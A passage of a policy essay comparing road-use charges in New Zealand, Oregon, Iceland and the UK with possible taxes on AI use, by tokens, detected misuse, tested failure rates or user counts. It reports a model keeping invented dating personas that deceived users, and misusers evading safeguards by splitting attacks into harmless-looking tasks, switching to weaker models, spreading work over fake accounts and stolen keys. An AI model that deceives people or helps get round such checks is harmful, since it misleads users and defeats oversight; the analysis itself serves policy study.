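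UK duties on petrol and diesel raised about £24 billion in 2024–25, according to Fakti.bg's *Electric Vehicle Excise Duty! UK introduces mileage-based tax for electric vehicles*. The UK government's *The introduction of Electric Vehicle Excise Duty (eVED)* (2026) forecasts that fuel duty receipts will fall to near zero by 2050. The loss of motoring taxes is the largest single long-term fiscal cost of successful decarbonisation, according to *What does faster take-up of electric cars mean for tax receipts?* by the OBR, the UK's fiscal watchdog. Several governments are therefore starting to charge drivers by distance instead.

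Similarly, training compute is becoming less closely linked to what deployed AI can do. Inference scaling lets users get more out of the same training run, as a better engine gets more miles out of a litre. But a driver who covered twice the distance in the same car paid twice the fuel duty, whereas a developer whose customers double their use owes no more tax on training. Fuel is therefore closer to the computation spent on inference. The link is also less completely broken for AI, because an electric car needs no petrol but every capable model still needs a lot of training.

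Fuel duty still works well as a tax on carbon, since a litre of petrol releases about the same amount of carbon in any engine and an electric car burns none. It works badly as a tax on congestion and road wear, because electric cars cause them too without using fuel. Training compute could likewise remain a reasonable base for taxing the risk of reaching a new capability first, while becoming a worse one for taxing the risks that come from use.

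### Four ways to charge for a mile

The rates below come from the NZ Transport Agency, the Oregon Department of Transportation (2026), Ísland.is' *Kilometer fee* and the UK government's *Electric Vehicle Excise Duty (eVED)* (2026).

| Scheme | Who pays | Rate | Record of distance | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand's road user charges | Owners of diesel, heavy and light electric vehicles | NZ$76 per 1,000 km for most light vehicles; NZ$315 for a two-axle truck over 12 tonnes with twin tyres on one axle | Odometer, with distance bought in advance | In force; petrol cars to join, with no date set |
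| Oregon's OReGO | Volunteers with efficient or electric cars | 2 US cents per mile | GPS device, the car's own data link or a photo of the odometer | Compulsory for existing electric cars from 1 July 2027 |
| Iceland's kilometre fee | Owners of all registered vehicles | ISK 6.95 per km up to 3.5 tonnes, rising with weight | Owner's odometer readings | In force for the whole fleet since 1 January 2026 |
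| UK's eVED | Keepers of electric and plug-in hybrid cars | 3p per mile, or 1.5p for plug-in hybrids | Owner's readings, checked at the annual roadworthiness test | Due on 1 April 2028, but not yet law |

New Zealand's scheme is the oldest, under legislation from 1977. Owners buy licences in blocks of 1,000 km and must buy more before the odometer passes the limit. Each licence bought online has an administration fee of NZ$12.44, which adds 16 per cent to the price of a single block for a light vehicle but less than 2 per cent to the price of ten blocks bought at once.

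Fuel duty is cheaper to collect than a distance charge, because the government charges it when fuel leaves the refinery or enters the country. NZCity calls fuel duty "essentially unavoidable" and notes that distance charges rely partly on owners' honesty. RNZ (2012) reported an official estimate that truck operators had evaded almost NZ$51 million in 2010/11, nearly 5 per cent of what the distance charge raised. The charge on light electric vehicles began in April 2024, and owners had until the end of May to buy a first licence. By 4 June, they had bought one for 93,261 of the 105,105 vehicles, according to Autofile's *EV owners flouting RUC rule* (2024). Owners of the rest risked a NZ$200 fine and a 10 per cent penalty on the unpaid charges.

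New Zealand is combining scales set into the road with number-plate cameras to catch trucks that pay for less weight than they carry. NZ Transport Agency's *Invoicing for RUC with data from weigh-in-motion scales* says the 12 planned sites will cover 46 per cent of the distance that heavy vehicles drive. CILT New Zealand's *Biggest change to RUC in 50 years* warns that paper licences and manual odometer checks would not suit the country's 3.5 million light petrol vehicles. The New Zealand Ministry of Transport's *Road user charges system* says the government wants private firms to offer electronic payment first, and will choose a date for petrol cars to join the system once it has seen how well that works.

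Since OReGO began in 2015, Oregon has relied on private firms to collect mileage reports, send bills and deal with customers. The state removed a cap of 5,000 vehicles in 2019, but only 1,160 were taking part on 30 June 2026, according to the Oregon Department of Transportation (2026). The terms may partly explain the low take-up. In a fee table from the department, joining cut the cost of registering an electric car for two years from $316 to $86. At 2 cents a mile, the $230 saving covered the charge for 5,750 miles a year over the two years, so anyone who drove further paid more by joining.

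The compulsory scheme will start with electric cars already on the road and add hybrids and new electric cars a year later. Streetsblog USA's *The End of Gas Pain* (2026) reported in April that Oregon still had to connect its systems with the vehicle registry and finish the links to private account managers. The bill, as described by the Oregon Legislative Assembly, will also let drivers pay a flat annual fee instead of a charge per mile. People who drive a lot have the most reason to choose the flat fee, and once they have paid it, driving more adds nothing to their tax.

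Iceland bills vehicle owners monthly for the distance it estimates they drive, and corrects the estimate when they submit a new odometer reading. It introduced the charge for electric cars and plug-in hybrids in 2024 and extended it to every vehicle in 2026, so drivers can't avoid it by choosing a different fuel.

The UK's charge will apply only to electric and plug-in hybrid cars, about 5.6 million of them in the first year. The government expects to raise £1.1 billion in that year and almost £1.9 billion two years later. Its policy paper mentions running costs for the licensing and vehicle-standards agencies but gives no figure. The OBR estimated that the charge and related budget measures would reduce electric car sales by about 120,000 over six years, or 2 per cent. Government modelling suggests that some people would keep petrol and diesel cars for longer. A token tax could similarly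 push people towards untaxed machines, although petrol drivers still pay fuel duty, at about twice the electric rate per mile.

The timetable could still change for political reasons. Fleet managers asked for a delay to 2030, but the October budget left the charge unchanged (Business Motoring, *Autumn Budget 2026*, 2026). New South Wales, in Australia, has delayed its own charge on electric vehicles until 2028 (Crosby, *EV road charge pushed back to 2028*, December 2026).

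### What a flat rate misses

A distance charge follows driving better than fuel duty does, but driving is only a proxy for the harm drivers do to other people. A uniform charge on a proxy can miss most of the harm, as Knittel and Sandler found with petrol taxes and pollution. An old car with a failing exhaust may emit far more pollution per litre than a new one, but both drivers pay the same duty per litre. Charging by the mile wouldn't fix this. Iceland's kilometre fee, for example, is the same for petrol, diesel and electric vehicles within a weight class, as CiTTi Magazine's *Iceland moves to nationwide fuel-neutral per-kilometre charging for all road vehicles* explains.

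Accident costs also depend on where people drive. The economists Aaron Edlin and Pinar Karaca-Mandic estimated that an extra driver adds a lot to other people's insurance costs in American states with dense traffic, and very little in states with empty roads. This may be because the number of possible collisions grows faster than the number of cars. Ten cars form 45 pairs that could collide, while 20 cars form 190. A mile driven in central Los Angeles can therefore impose a much larger cost than a mile driven in North Dakota, even with the same car and driver. Similarly, an AI agent's tokens can impose a much larger cost when the agent works in a bank's payment system than when it runs on a test computer.

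Congestion charges deal with this by varying the price. Singapore and Stockholm charge drivers for passing particular points, in amounts that vary by time of day. Traffic into central Stockholm fell when the city tried its charge in 2006, largely came back after the trial, and fell again when the charge returned. The authorities needed only cameras where the charge applied, not a record of everyone's journeys. An AI tax might similarly apply when an agent gains access to something sensitive, instead of applying to everything it writes.

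New Zealand varies its rates by vehicle instead. According to the New Zealand Ministry of Transport's *Methodology used for road user charges rates*, it has more than 80 rates, which reflect costs such as road wear, the space a vehicle takes up and the policing of heavy vehicles. The rate per 1,000 km is NZ$238 for a four-axle trailer and NZ$179 for one with five or more axles. More axles spread the load and reduce road wear, so the lower rate gives operators a reason to choose trailers that do less damage. A flat charge per kilometre would give them no such reason, just as a flat token tax gives a provider no reason to install monitoring.

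Even 80 rates leave a lot out. The NZ Transport Agency will not usually reduce the charge for a truck that always travels empty, or take account of what its owner uses it for. The charge for light vehicles barely reflects road damage. CILT New Zealand reports that only about NZ$1 of the rate covers road wear that depends on weight, while the rest helps pay for things like new roads, policing and public transport. The light-vehicle charge is mostly a way of raising money from road users, so it would be a poor model for a corrective tax.

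### Accuracy and privacy

Charging by place requires knowing where people drive, and many drivers don't want the government to know. Oregon's OReGO program lets drivers choose how to report their miles. Those with a GPS device pay nothing for miles outside the state, but those who report by odometer photo or through a car's data link without GPS pay for every mile. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year, 3,000 of them in other states, would owe $180 with GPS and $240 without it, so keeping their location private would cost them $60 a year.

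The UK government ruled out charging by location, to protect privacy. As a result, the charge can't be higher in a traffic jam than on an empty road, and British drivers will pay for miles they drive in France. The government accepts this second effect because those miles are a very small share of the total. It also chose not to ask drivers of plug-in hybrids how many miles they cover on electricity, so they will all pay half the electric rate, however often they charge the battery.

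The UK gave up further accuracy to save people trouble. It had proposed extra odometer checks for cars under three years old, which don't yet need an annual test, but dropped them after drivers and fleet companies objected. Fleets will be able to submit estimates instead of readings. Many consultation respondents warned that a mileage charge would encourage odometer tampering, and officials will be able to order a check if they suspect it. The government is also developing an option for drivers to let their cars report mileage automatically.

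For AI, the closest equivalent to location data is what people ask a model. A provider can count tokens without reading conversations, but charging more for dangerous requests would require inspecting what customers write. Many people would probably find that more intrusive than a GPS device.

A model's size, an agent's permissions and the provider's monitoring are like a truck's weight and number of axles. Officials could check them and vary the tax accordingly without reading anyone's conversations. But a business can change an agent's permissions in seconds, whereas a truck's number of axles is unlikely to change between inspections. Basing the tax rate on software settings would therefore require a record of when they changed.

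Oregon lets drivers choose how to report their mileage, and a similar choice could work for an AI tax. In the earlier example, a million tokens caused $4 of expected harm without a monitoring system and $1 with one. The default tax could be $4 per million tokens, falling to $1 for providers that let an inspector confirm that their monitoring works. A provider that valued its secrecy at more than $3 per million tokens could refuse inspection and pay the default. The most careless providers would gain nothing from an inspection, so the default has to reflect the harm they do rather than the industry average.

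### Where cars and models differ

All four schemes rely on a register of vehicles. New Zealand could work out that about 11 per cent of electric vehicles had no licence because it knew how many vehicles should have had one. No government has a similar register of running copies of AI models. A government could count the tokens that known providers reported, but it would have no total to compare them with.

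An odometer also keeps a running total, so if a British driver reports too few miles one year, a later test, sale or scrapping should reveal the gap. Somebody who runs a model on a rented server can delete the model and its logs, then start another copy elsewhere with no record of the first. They can also run a thousand copies at once, whereas someone who wants a thousand cars has to buy them, each with its own number plate and odometer.

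Large AI services would be easier to tax than driving, because the providers already count their customers' tokens in order to bill them, while the UK has to collect mileage readings from millions of car owners. Charging those providers would be more like collecting fuel duty at the refinery. Models that people run themselves would be harder to tax than driving.

Cars also have many accidents, most of them small, so insurers and economists can estimate how the cost of accidents varies with traffic, place and distance. If accidents are independent, the relative statistical error in an estimated accident rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of accidents, which is about 1 per cent for 10,000 accidents and about 50 per cent for four.

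If no catastrophe has occurred, the data can only set an upper limit on the rate of catastrophes. If AI agents completed a billion similar, independent tasks without one, a standard statistical rule would put that limit at about three per billion tasks, with 95 per cent confidence. If a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the expected harm per task could be anything from almost nothing to $300, so a tax of one cent and a tax of $100 would both be consistent with the record. More tasks without a catastrophe would narrow the range, but only if the next models were as safe as the last ones and people used them in similar ways. Data on smaller incidents would also help if they had the same causes as large ones.

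Road charges also have the advantage that hardly any drivers mean to cause harm. An average cost per mile is a sensible price for people who sometimes have accidents, but not for a getaway driver, who pays the same 3p a mile as everyone else and perhaps drives only two miles. Governments rely on the police to stop getaway drivers, not on road charges. A tax on AI misuse would be aimed at people much more like getaway drivers than ordinary motorists.

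## Misuse concentrated in few queries

When harmful requests are rare, the average harm per request can be small even when the worst ones are very harmful. Suppose people send AI models a billion queries, and 1,000 of them are requests for help with crimes or weapons, each with an expected harm of $10,000. The total expected harm is $10 million, or an average of one cent per query.

A tax of one cent per query would match that average. If nobody changed their behaviour, it would raise $10 million, of which misusers would pay $10. One cent would not deter someone planning a crime worth thousands of dollars, so the tax would prevent none of the harm. The government could use the money to compensate victims, if it could identify them. But in practice the tax would deter some harmless queries, and under Diamond's formula the best rate is zero if no misuser responds to it.

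Officials could learn very little about changes in harm from changes in volume. If misusers sent 2,000 queries instead of 1,000, the harm would double but total volume would rise by only 0.0001 per cent. If harmless traffic doubled, tax receipts would double with no change in harm.

### What the published figures count

The example assumes that one query in a million is harmful. This is hard to check against real traffic because developers mostly publish how often they acted rather than how often people misused their models. The figures below come from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) and launch announcement for its Claude Fable 5 model, and from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The refusal figure comes from *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that reviews how developers screen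 their traffic.

| Developer and period | Figure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | 11.4 million accounts | Bans for breaking any of its rules, including those on unsupported countries | The total number of accounts, and how serious each violation was |
| Anthropic, March 2025–March 2026 | 832 accounts | Bans for malicious hacking with enough evidence for detailed study | Other hacking bans, and hackers who escaped notice |
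| Anthropic, June 2026 | Under 5 per cent of sessions | Fable 5 sessions in which a safeguard triggered | How many were harmless, and any misuse that triggered nothing |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 0.38 percentage points | Extra refusals on Claude.ai after it added new misuse filters | How many of the refused requests were harmful |
| OpenAI, February 2024–October 2025 | Over 40 networks | Groups that OpenAI disrupted and reported on | Their share of accounts or traffic |

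Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), and 1.45 million in the second half, according to the January 2026 edition. In the first half of 2026 it banned 11.4 million, more than 16 times as many as a year earlier. Misuse may not have grown as fast, because one organisation can create thousands of fake accounts and better detection also leads to more bans. Anthropic reversed about 42,000 of the latest bans, roughly a tenth of those that users appealed.

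The number of flagged sessions depends heavily on how a developer sets its filters, so it can fall without any drop in malicious use. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then retrained the filter to allow more harmless ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that, in testing, the retrained filter sent about 85 per cent fewer biology requests to a weaker model. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported 60 per cent fewer false alarms in cybersecurity, partly because the company had decided to let users search for software vulnerabilities.

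A flag also doesn't establish what the user intended. Anthropic's filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a flag (Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*).

In the study of 832 accounts, Anthropic rated 33 per cent as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56 per cent in the second six. An account's risk level did not correlate with whether its user worked through a chat window, an API or a coding tool. Taxing API access more than chat, for example, would therefore not single out the worst attackers.

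### When an hour is enough

Misusing AI for weapons may take very little inference volume, because one good answer to a hard technical question can help more than thousands of routine ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a customer who had Claude draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The proposed research, on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, could help people weaken such viruses or make them more dangerous. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm, and says the report's cases aren't typical misuse.

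If that hour took 5 million tokens, a levy of 50 cents per million would have added $2.50 to the cost. The account's total volume would not have identified this customer either, because the account belonged to a reseller that passed on tens of thousands of messages in a few days for more than a dozen unrelated customers.

Another researcher, however, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on bird flu. Anthropic's filters blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used the weakest ones, which Anthropic judged to be of limited help. Weaker models usually cost less per token, so under a percentage tax this researcher would have paid less tax per message than someone planning a holiday with a stronger model.

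### When misuse needs volume

Fraud, automated hacking and the mass copying of a model's outputs usually take many more queries. In April 2026, a company running a network of deceptive dating apps used Claude to send about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The apps used more than 4,700 invented personalities to talk to at least 25,000 people, and told them they were meeting real humans.

The largest numbers come from distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI developers of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic later attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. The company has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its models, but it also argues that a copy can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards.

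Hacking falls in between. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and, at its peak, made thousands of requests, at several operations per second. Each task looked legitimate by itself, but Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection.

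Volume can help a provider notice this kind of misuse, but that doesn't make it a good tax base. A tax of one cent per request would cost a spy agency $100 for 10,000 requests. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would cost it about $1.5 million, which is probably too little to deter a company trying to catch up with the best models.

People who misuse a model may not pay the tax. Networks that resell access to Claude often use stolen credit cards and API keys, and one group of hackers used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A tax on those queries would have added to the bill of the company that owned the key.

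Heavy users could also easily avoid a higher rate by spreading their queries across accounts. At the peak of the Alibaba campaign, nearly 3 million exchanges a day came from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 860 per account. In the earlier campaign, accounts averaged under 700 exchanges each over the whole campaign. A business with a busy customer-service agent could easily generate more. Providers can see the suspicious pattern only by linking the accounts, which requires access to payment details and network data.

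People who misuse AI also divide their work between AI companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. The dating network used Claude for its conversations, a small model from another company to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model for pictures. A tax that rose with a customer's volume at each provider would not account for the customer's total use across providers.

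Influence campaigns can use few tokens even when they produce many posts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several social media platforms. Like a finished attack program, that code can run without further queries.

### Narrower things to tax

A government could instead charge only for access to the most dangerous capabilities. Developers already offer some of these separately. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public and launched Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, for a small group of vetted organisations. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens at launch, so access to Mythos 5 depends on vetting rather than price. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a similar access programme for biologists that the company is developing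 with the US government.

A high price would be a poor substitute for this vetting, because a spy agency could afford it more easily than a hospital's security team. But a charge could cover the risk that remains after vetting. Suppose each approved organisation has a one-in-100,000 chance per year of misusing or leaking its access, at a cost to outsiders of $1 billion. The expected cost is $10,000 a year, and a charge of that amount per organisation would give the developer a reason to turn down applicants who would gain little from the stronger model. Organisations that use the model to protect other people's systems should pay less, since their work also benefits outsiders.

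Another option is to charge providers for each account whose owner they haven't identified. Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents in April 2026, as Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reports, and can require checks when it sees signs of abuse. A monthly charge of $5 per unverified account would come to $120,000 for 24,000 fake accounts, but only $5 for a lone criminal with one account. It would therefore work best against groups that need many accounts, and would encourage providers to verify more customers.

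Verification also has limits. A stolen key may belong to a company that passed every check. After Anthropic banned one reseller platform that served virologists, its operator returned within days and was using subscriptions registered to new identities within weeks. Some harmless users, such as dissidents and whistleblowers, have good reasons to stay anonymous, and under this tax they would probably pay more or lose access.

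The base closest to the harm would be the misuse that a provider fails to stop. Officials can't count it directly, but they could hire testers to send disguised harmful requests and measure how many succeed. The tax would then be:

tax = estimated real attempts × share that succeed × harm per success

Anthropic has published test results of this kind. *Exstill* reports that adding classifiers (separate AI systems that check each request and reply) cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic attacks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. Suppose the 1,000 harmful queries in the first example succeed at the same rates, and each would do $10,000 of expected harm if answered. The provider would owe $8.6 million without the classifiers and $440,000 with them. Under a one-cent tax on every query, it would owe about $10 million either way.

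The testers can measure the success rate fairly precisely, but officials would have to guess the number of real attempts and the harm from each. Real attackers may also behave differently from testers. GTG-1002 divided its work into tasks that looked harmless, so tests that use only single requests would miss this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which evaluates newer versions of Anthropic's filters, counts the serious vulnerabilities that human testers find per thousand queries. That figure depends on how skilled and persistent the testers are, so a tax office would need to send similar testers to every provider, with new attacks each time.

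### The trouble with taxing detected misuse

Charging providers for the misuse they detect would reward them for not looking. It would be much simpler, since many of them already keep those records, but a provider could cut its tax by finding less. Suppose a provider has 1,000 serious misusers and the tax is $10,000 for each one it finds. It owes $9 million if a good investigations team finds 900 of them, but only $1 million if a poor team finds 100. The provider therefore saves $8 million in tax by doing worse, as well as the salaries of the better investigators.

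The tax would also charge for the wrong cases. A provider can often stop the misuse it finds, so most of the remaining harm comes from misuse it misses, which would go untaxed. If every ban were taxed, Anthropic would have owed over 16 times as much for the first half of 2026 as for the same period in 2025, perhaps mainly because it had become better at finding fake accounts. Retraining the biology filter would have cut its bill for biology flags by about 85 per cent under a tax on every flag.

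Companies would also cooperate less. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) says that OpenAI's investigation of a Cambodian fraud network began with a lead from WhatsApp, and that OpenAI later shared what it learned with other companies. If every confirmed case led to a tax bill, a company might be reluctant to investigate such a lead, or might pass leads to its rivals to raise their taxes.

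One solution is to charge much more for misuse that outsiders discover than for misuse that the provider reports. Suppose victims, police or other companies expose one in ten of the cases that a provider doesn't report. If each case causes $10,000 of harm, the charge for an exposed case should be $100,000, so that the provider expects to pay $10,000 for each unreported case. A provider that finds a case then gains by reporting it if the charge for a reported case is below $10,000. If reporting is free, the provider also has a reason to spend up to $10,000 on investigations for each case it finds.

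This works less well if outsiders rarely trace harm back to a model. If they traced only one case in 10,000, the charge would have to be $100 million, which would bankrupt many small providers. Discovery by outsiders would also come far too late for misuse that could end in a catastrophe.

### What a price adds to prevention

Most misuse that needs few queries calls for prevention, and some of the costs are known. The classifiers in Anthropic's test added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run the model. If a query costs half a cent to run, screening a billion of them would cost about $1.2 million and prevent roughly $8.2 million of harm in the example above. It might also wrongly refuse 3.8 million harmless requests, if nearly all the extra refusals were mistakes. Screening is worthwhile if each wrong refusal costs the user less than about $1.80. Sending doubtful requests to a weaker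 model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, reduces that cost because the user still gets an answer.

Officials could use the same classifiers to charge about $2 for each flagged query instead of refusing it. Many harmless users would pay or give up, but a serious attacker would pay. Screening also acts before the model replies, whereas a tax office, as Mowshowitz points out, might not notice an unpaid bill until the damage was done.

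Newer systems make screening cheaper by running a simple check on all traffic and a more expensive one only on traffic the first flags. But classifiers can't settle every case. Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that reliably identifying intent in highly technical work is impossible, and that vetting users is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities.

A price is more useful for influencing providers, who pay for safeguards and may lose customers over them. The founder of a company that helps businesses choose between models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Charging providers for misuse they fail to stop would offset some of this commercial pressure to relax safeguards.

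The charge would need to cover every provider, because misusers look for the weakest safeguards. When Claude would refuse a request, the platform that served virologists automatically sent it to a competitor's model. Anthropic also reports that employees of the Chinese developer Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Fable 5 and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model, because they thought the safeguards were weaker. A charge that fell as a provider's test results improved would keep rewarding improvement, whereas a law requiring all providers to screen their traffic would give them little reason to exceed the minimum standard.

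Taxing users directly makes the most sense for mass misuse that filters can't recognise and that earns little per message. The dating network may be an example, because the deception wasn't visible in any single exchange and Claude stayed in character in nearly all the conversations Anthropic sampled. A tax of one cent per message would have cost the network about $23,600 in two weeks, or at most 94 cents for each person it deceived. If the average victim spent less than that on the app, the tax could have made the scheme unprofitable, but it would also have closed honest companion apps with similar margins.

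## The number of users as a base

The company behind the deceptive dating apps was a single customer of Anthropic, but its invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people. A tax on users could have charged the company for one user or for at least 25,000, depending on how the law defined a user.

### What counts as a user

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, defines a model's reach as the number of people who directly interact with it. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot but not someone who reads an article the chatbot wrote, because otherwise nearly everyone on the internet would count. Röttger and colleagues would count registered users who send more than a set number of requests in a set period, such as a month. For services without registration,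 they would count internet addresses, which is less accurate because one person can use several.

Suppose an AI company runs its own chatbot and also sells its model to other businesses. These invented figures all describe the same month:

| What the tax office counts | Number | Tax at $1 each |
|---|---|---|
| Registered chatbot accounts | 40 million | $40 million |
| Accounts active in the past month | 12 million | $12 million |
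| Accounts active in the past week | 7 million | $7 million |
| Business customers | 20,000 | $20,000 |
| People who used the model through those businesses' products | 90 million | $90 million |

The online retailer from the earlier examples would be one of the 20,000 business customers, and its shoppers would appear only in the last row. The AI company may not know how many shoppers there are, because it sees only the retailer's requests. Röttger and colleagues would therefore require every sizeable business that runs an interface to report its own users, and would add up the reports for each model. Someone who used the same model through two companies would be counted twice. The researchers expect this to matter little, which is reasonable when the aim is to see whether a model has millions of users, but a tax based on the count would charge twice for that person.

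Officials would have trouble checking reported user numbers independently. Downloads and search trends measure a model's popularity rather than its use, and surveys don't help much because people often don't know which model they are using.

A company that reports in good faith can still reach several different totals. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, a service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU can face stricter duties. Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a dispute over the adult site Stripchat, whose owner reported about 31 million. The owner had removed duplicate visits from people with several devices, then deducted 49 per cent for visitors who left after one page. The Commission replied that the figures already left out most of these one-page visitors, and counted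 about 62 million users. The owner later revised its figure for the same months to about 37 million. In October 2026, the EU's General Court accepted the Commission's approach and held that the revision came too late to matter. A tax of €1 per user would have been about €31 million higher on the Commission's count than on the owner's first count.

### Harms that grow with reach

A widely used model can influence what millions of people believe without being especially capable. Röttger and colleagues give the example of a model that tends to argue against AI regulation when asked about it. Each conversation might matter very little, but together they could shift public opinion. The researchers think such harms are almost certainly happening already, through ordinary use rather than deliberate misuse.

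*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how much a conversation can change someone's mind, covering 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI model that tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the AI models raised agreement by about 13 points, ordinary online workers by 4.7, professional canvassers by 6.9, the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 7.2 and elite debaters by 8.3.

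In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI model raised the average donation by about 21p, compared with about 7p for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

The AI models seem to have won by supplying more information. Their replies averaged 294 words and began almost immediately, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had trained against them. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. A flat charge per user would not reward a provider for making its model more accurate.

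These results do not show how much AI could move a whole population. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable. But nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effect last. The participants had volunteered for paid studies, and most people would not give a stranger's political argument 14 minutes of attention. Rival campaigns could also use the same models and partly cancel each other out.

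Multiplying 1.9 points by the number of chatbot users would therefore be a mistake, because the researchers had instructed the models to persuade, while most users ask about things like recipes or spreadsheets. A campaign that used AI to persuade voters might target a million people from one account, so the relevant count would be the people targeted, who may never have signed up for an AI service.

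Dependence on chatbots probably grows with the number of users too, but there is less evidence about it. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that Google's latest risk report under the Act adds users' unhealthy relationships with chatbots to its list of risks. This shows that the company takes the risk seriously, but it doesn't show how many people are affected. The number of users would also be a crude measure of dependence, because a homework helper that a million people open twice a week would owe the same tax as a companion app that a million people talk to every night. Much of the harm falls on the users themselves, so a corrective tax would leave that part out.

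The case for counting users is stronger for a fault that affects many people at once. Suppose each AI model has a 1 per cent chance per year of a faulty update that makes it give dangerous advice about a medicine, and that this advice puts one user in 100,000 in hospital. If 100 million people use the same model, the fault puts 1,000 people in hospital at once. If they are split equally among ten unrelated models, each fault puts 100 people in hospital. The expected number of hospital admissions is ten a year in both cases, but hospitals can cope with 100 extra patients more easily than with 1,000. A charge per user that rose with the size of the model's user base could reflect that difference. It would have to count people by model rather than by app, because ten apps running on the same model would fail together.

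### Harms that don't

Röttger and colleagues write that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes". They treat the dangers of highly capable models as a separate problem and leave out the danger of using a model in a critical setting, such as a hospital or bank.

Under a tax on users, the bank and the lone criminal from the first section would owe almost nothing. A developer that kept a dangerous model for internal use would owe nothing if the tax counted only outside users.

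The number of users would track misuse fairly well if misusers were the same share of every provider's users, but misusers look for weak safeguards. Suppose a careful provider has 100 million users, of whom one in a million is a serious misuser, and a careless provider has one million users, of whom one in 5,000 is. The careful provider has 100 serious misusers and the careless one has 200, but under a per-user tax the careful provider would owe 100 times as much.

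### User counts in European law

European law already uses the number of users to help decide which AI models face stricter rules. The AI Act's main test is training compute, but according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, the Commission can also designate a model after an "overall assessment" of the criteria in Annex XIII. One criterion is the number of registered end-users, with no threshold. Another is whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach. According to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the law presumes such an impact once the model "has been made available to at least 10 000 registered business users" established in the EU.

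Reaching 10,000 business users therefore establishes one criterion, and the Commission still has to weigh the others, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use. The wording also counts businesses that have access to a model but don't use it. That may be sensible for a regulator trying to spot important models early, but a tax on the same count would charge for thousands of customers who never sent a request.

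The Digital Services Act goes further and bases a fee on the number of users. The fee pays for the Commission's supervision of the largest platforms and search engines, and works roughly like this:

fee = total cost of supervision × (service's users ÷ users of all designated services)

The fee is adjusted for services designated for only part of the year and capped according to the provider's profit. Companies paid €54.8 million in 2025 to cover the following year's costs, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). A service with 5 per cent of the combined users would owe about €2.7 million if the cap did not apply. If each of the 24 services designated at the end of 2025 had at least 45 million users, the average fee was at most about 5 cents per user.

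The cap has made the fee controversial. According to PYMNTS's *EU Court Tells Commission to Redraft Digital Services Act Fee Rules* (2025), Meta complained that companies running at a loss pay nothing, however many users they have. An AI fee with the same cap would exempt any developer that had not yet made a profit.

TikTok and Meta also challenged how the Commission counted users for the 2023 fee. Companies had counted users differently, and some had kept their figures confidential, so the Commission applied one method to every service. It used data from two outside firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb. TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the companies' own figures.

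In September 2025, the EU General Court annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok, but on narrower grounds. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the court accepted that the Commission could use a common method and outside data. But it considered the counting method an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have put it in a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation to which the European Parliament and the member states' governments can object. The Commission had only attached the method to each company's fee decision. Tar and Newman (2025), in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*, point out that the court did not settle whether the outside estimates were fair.

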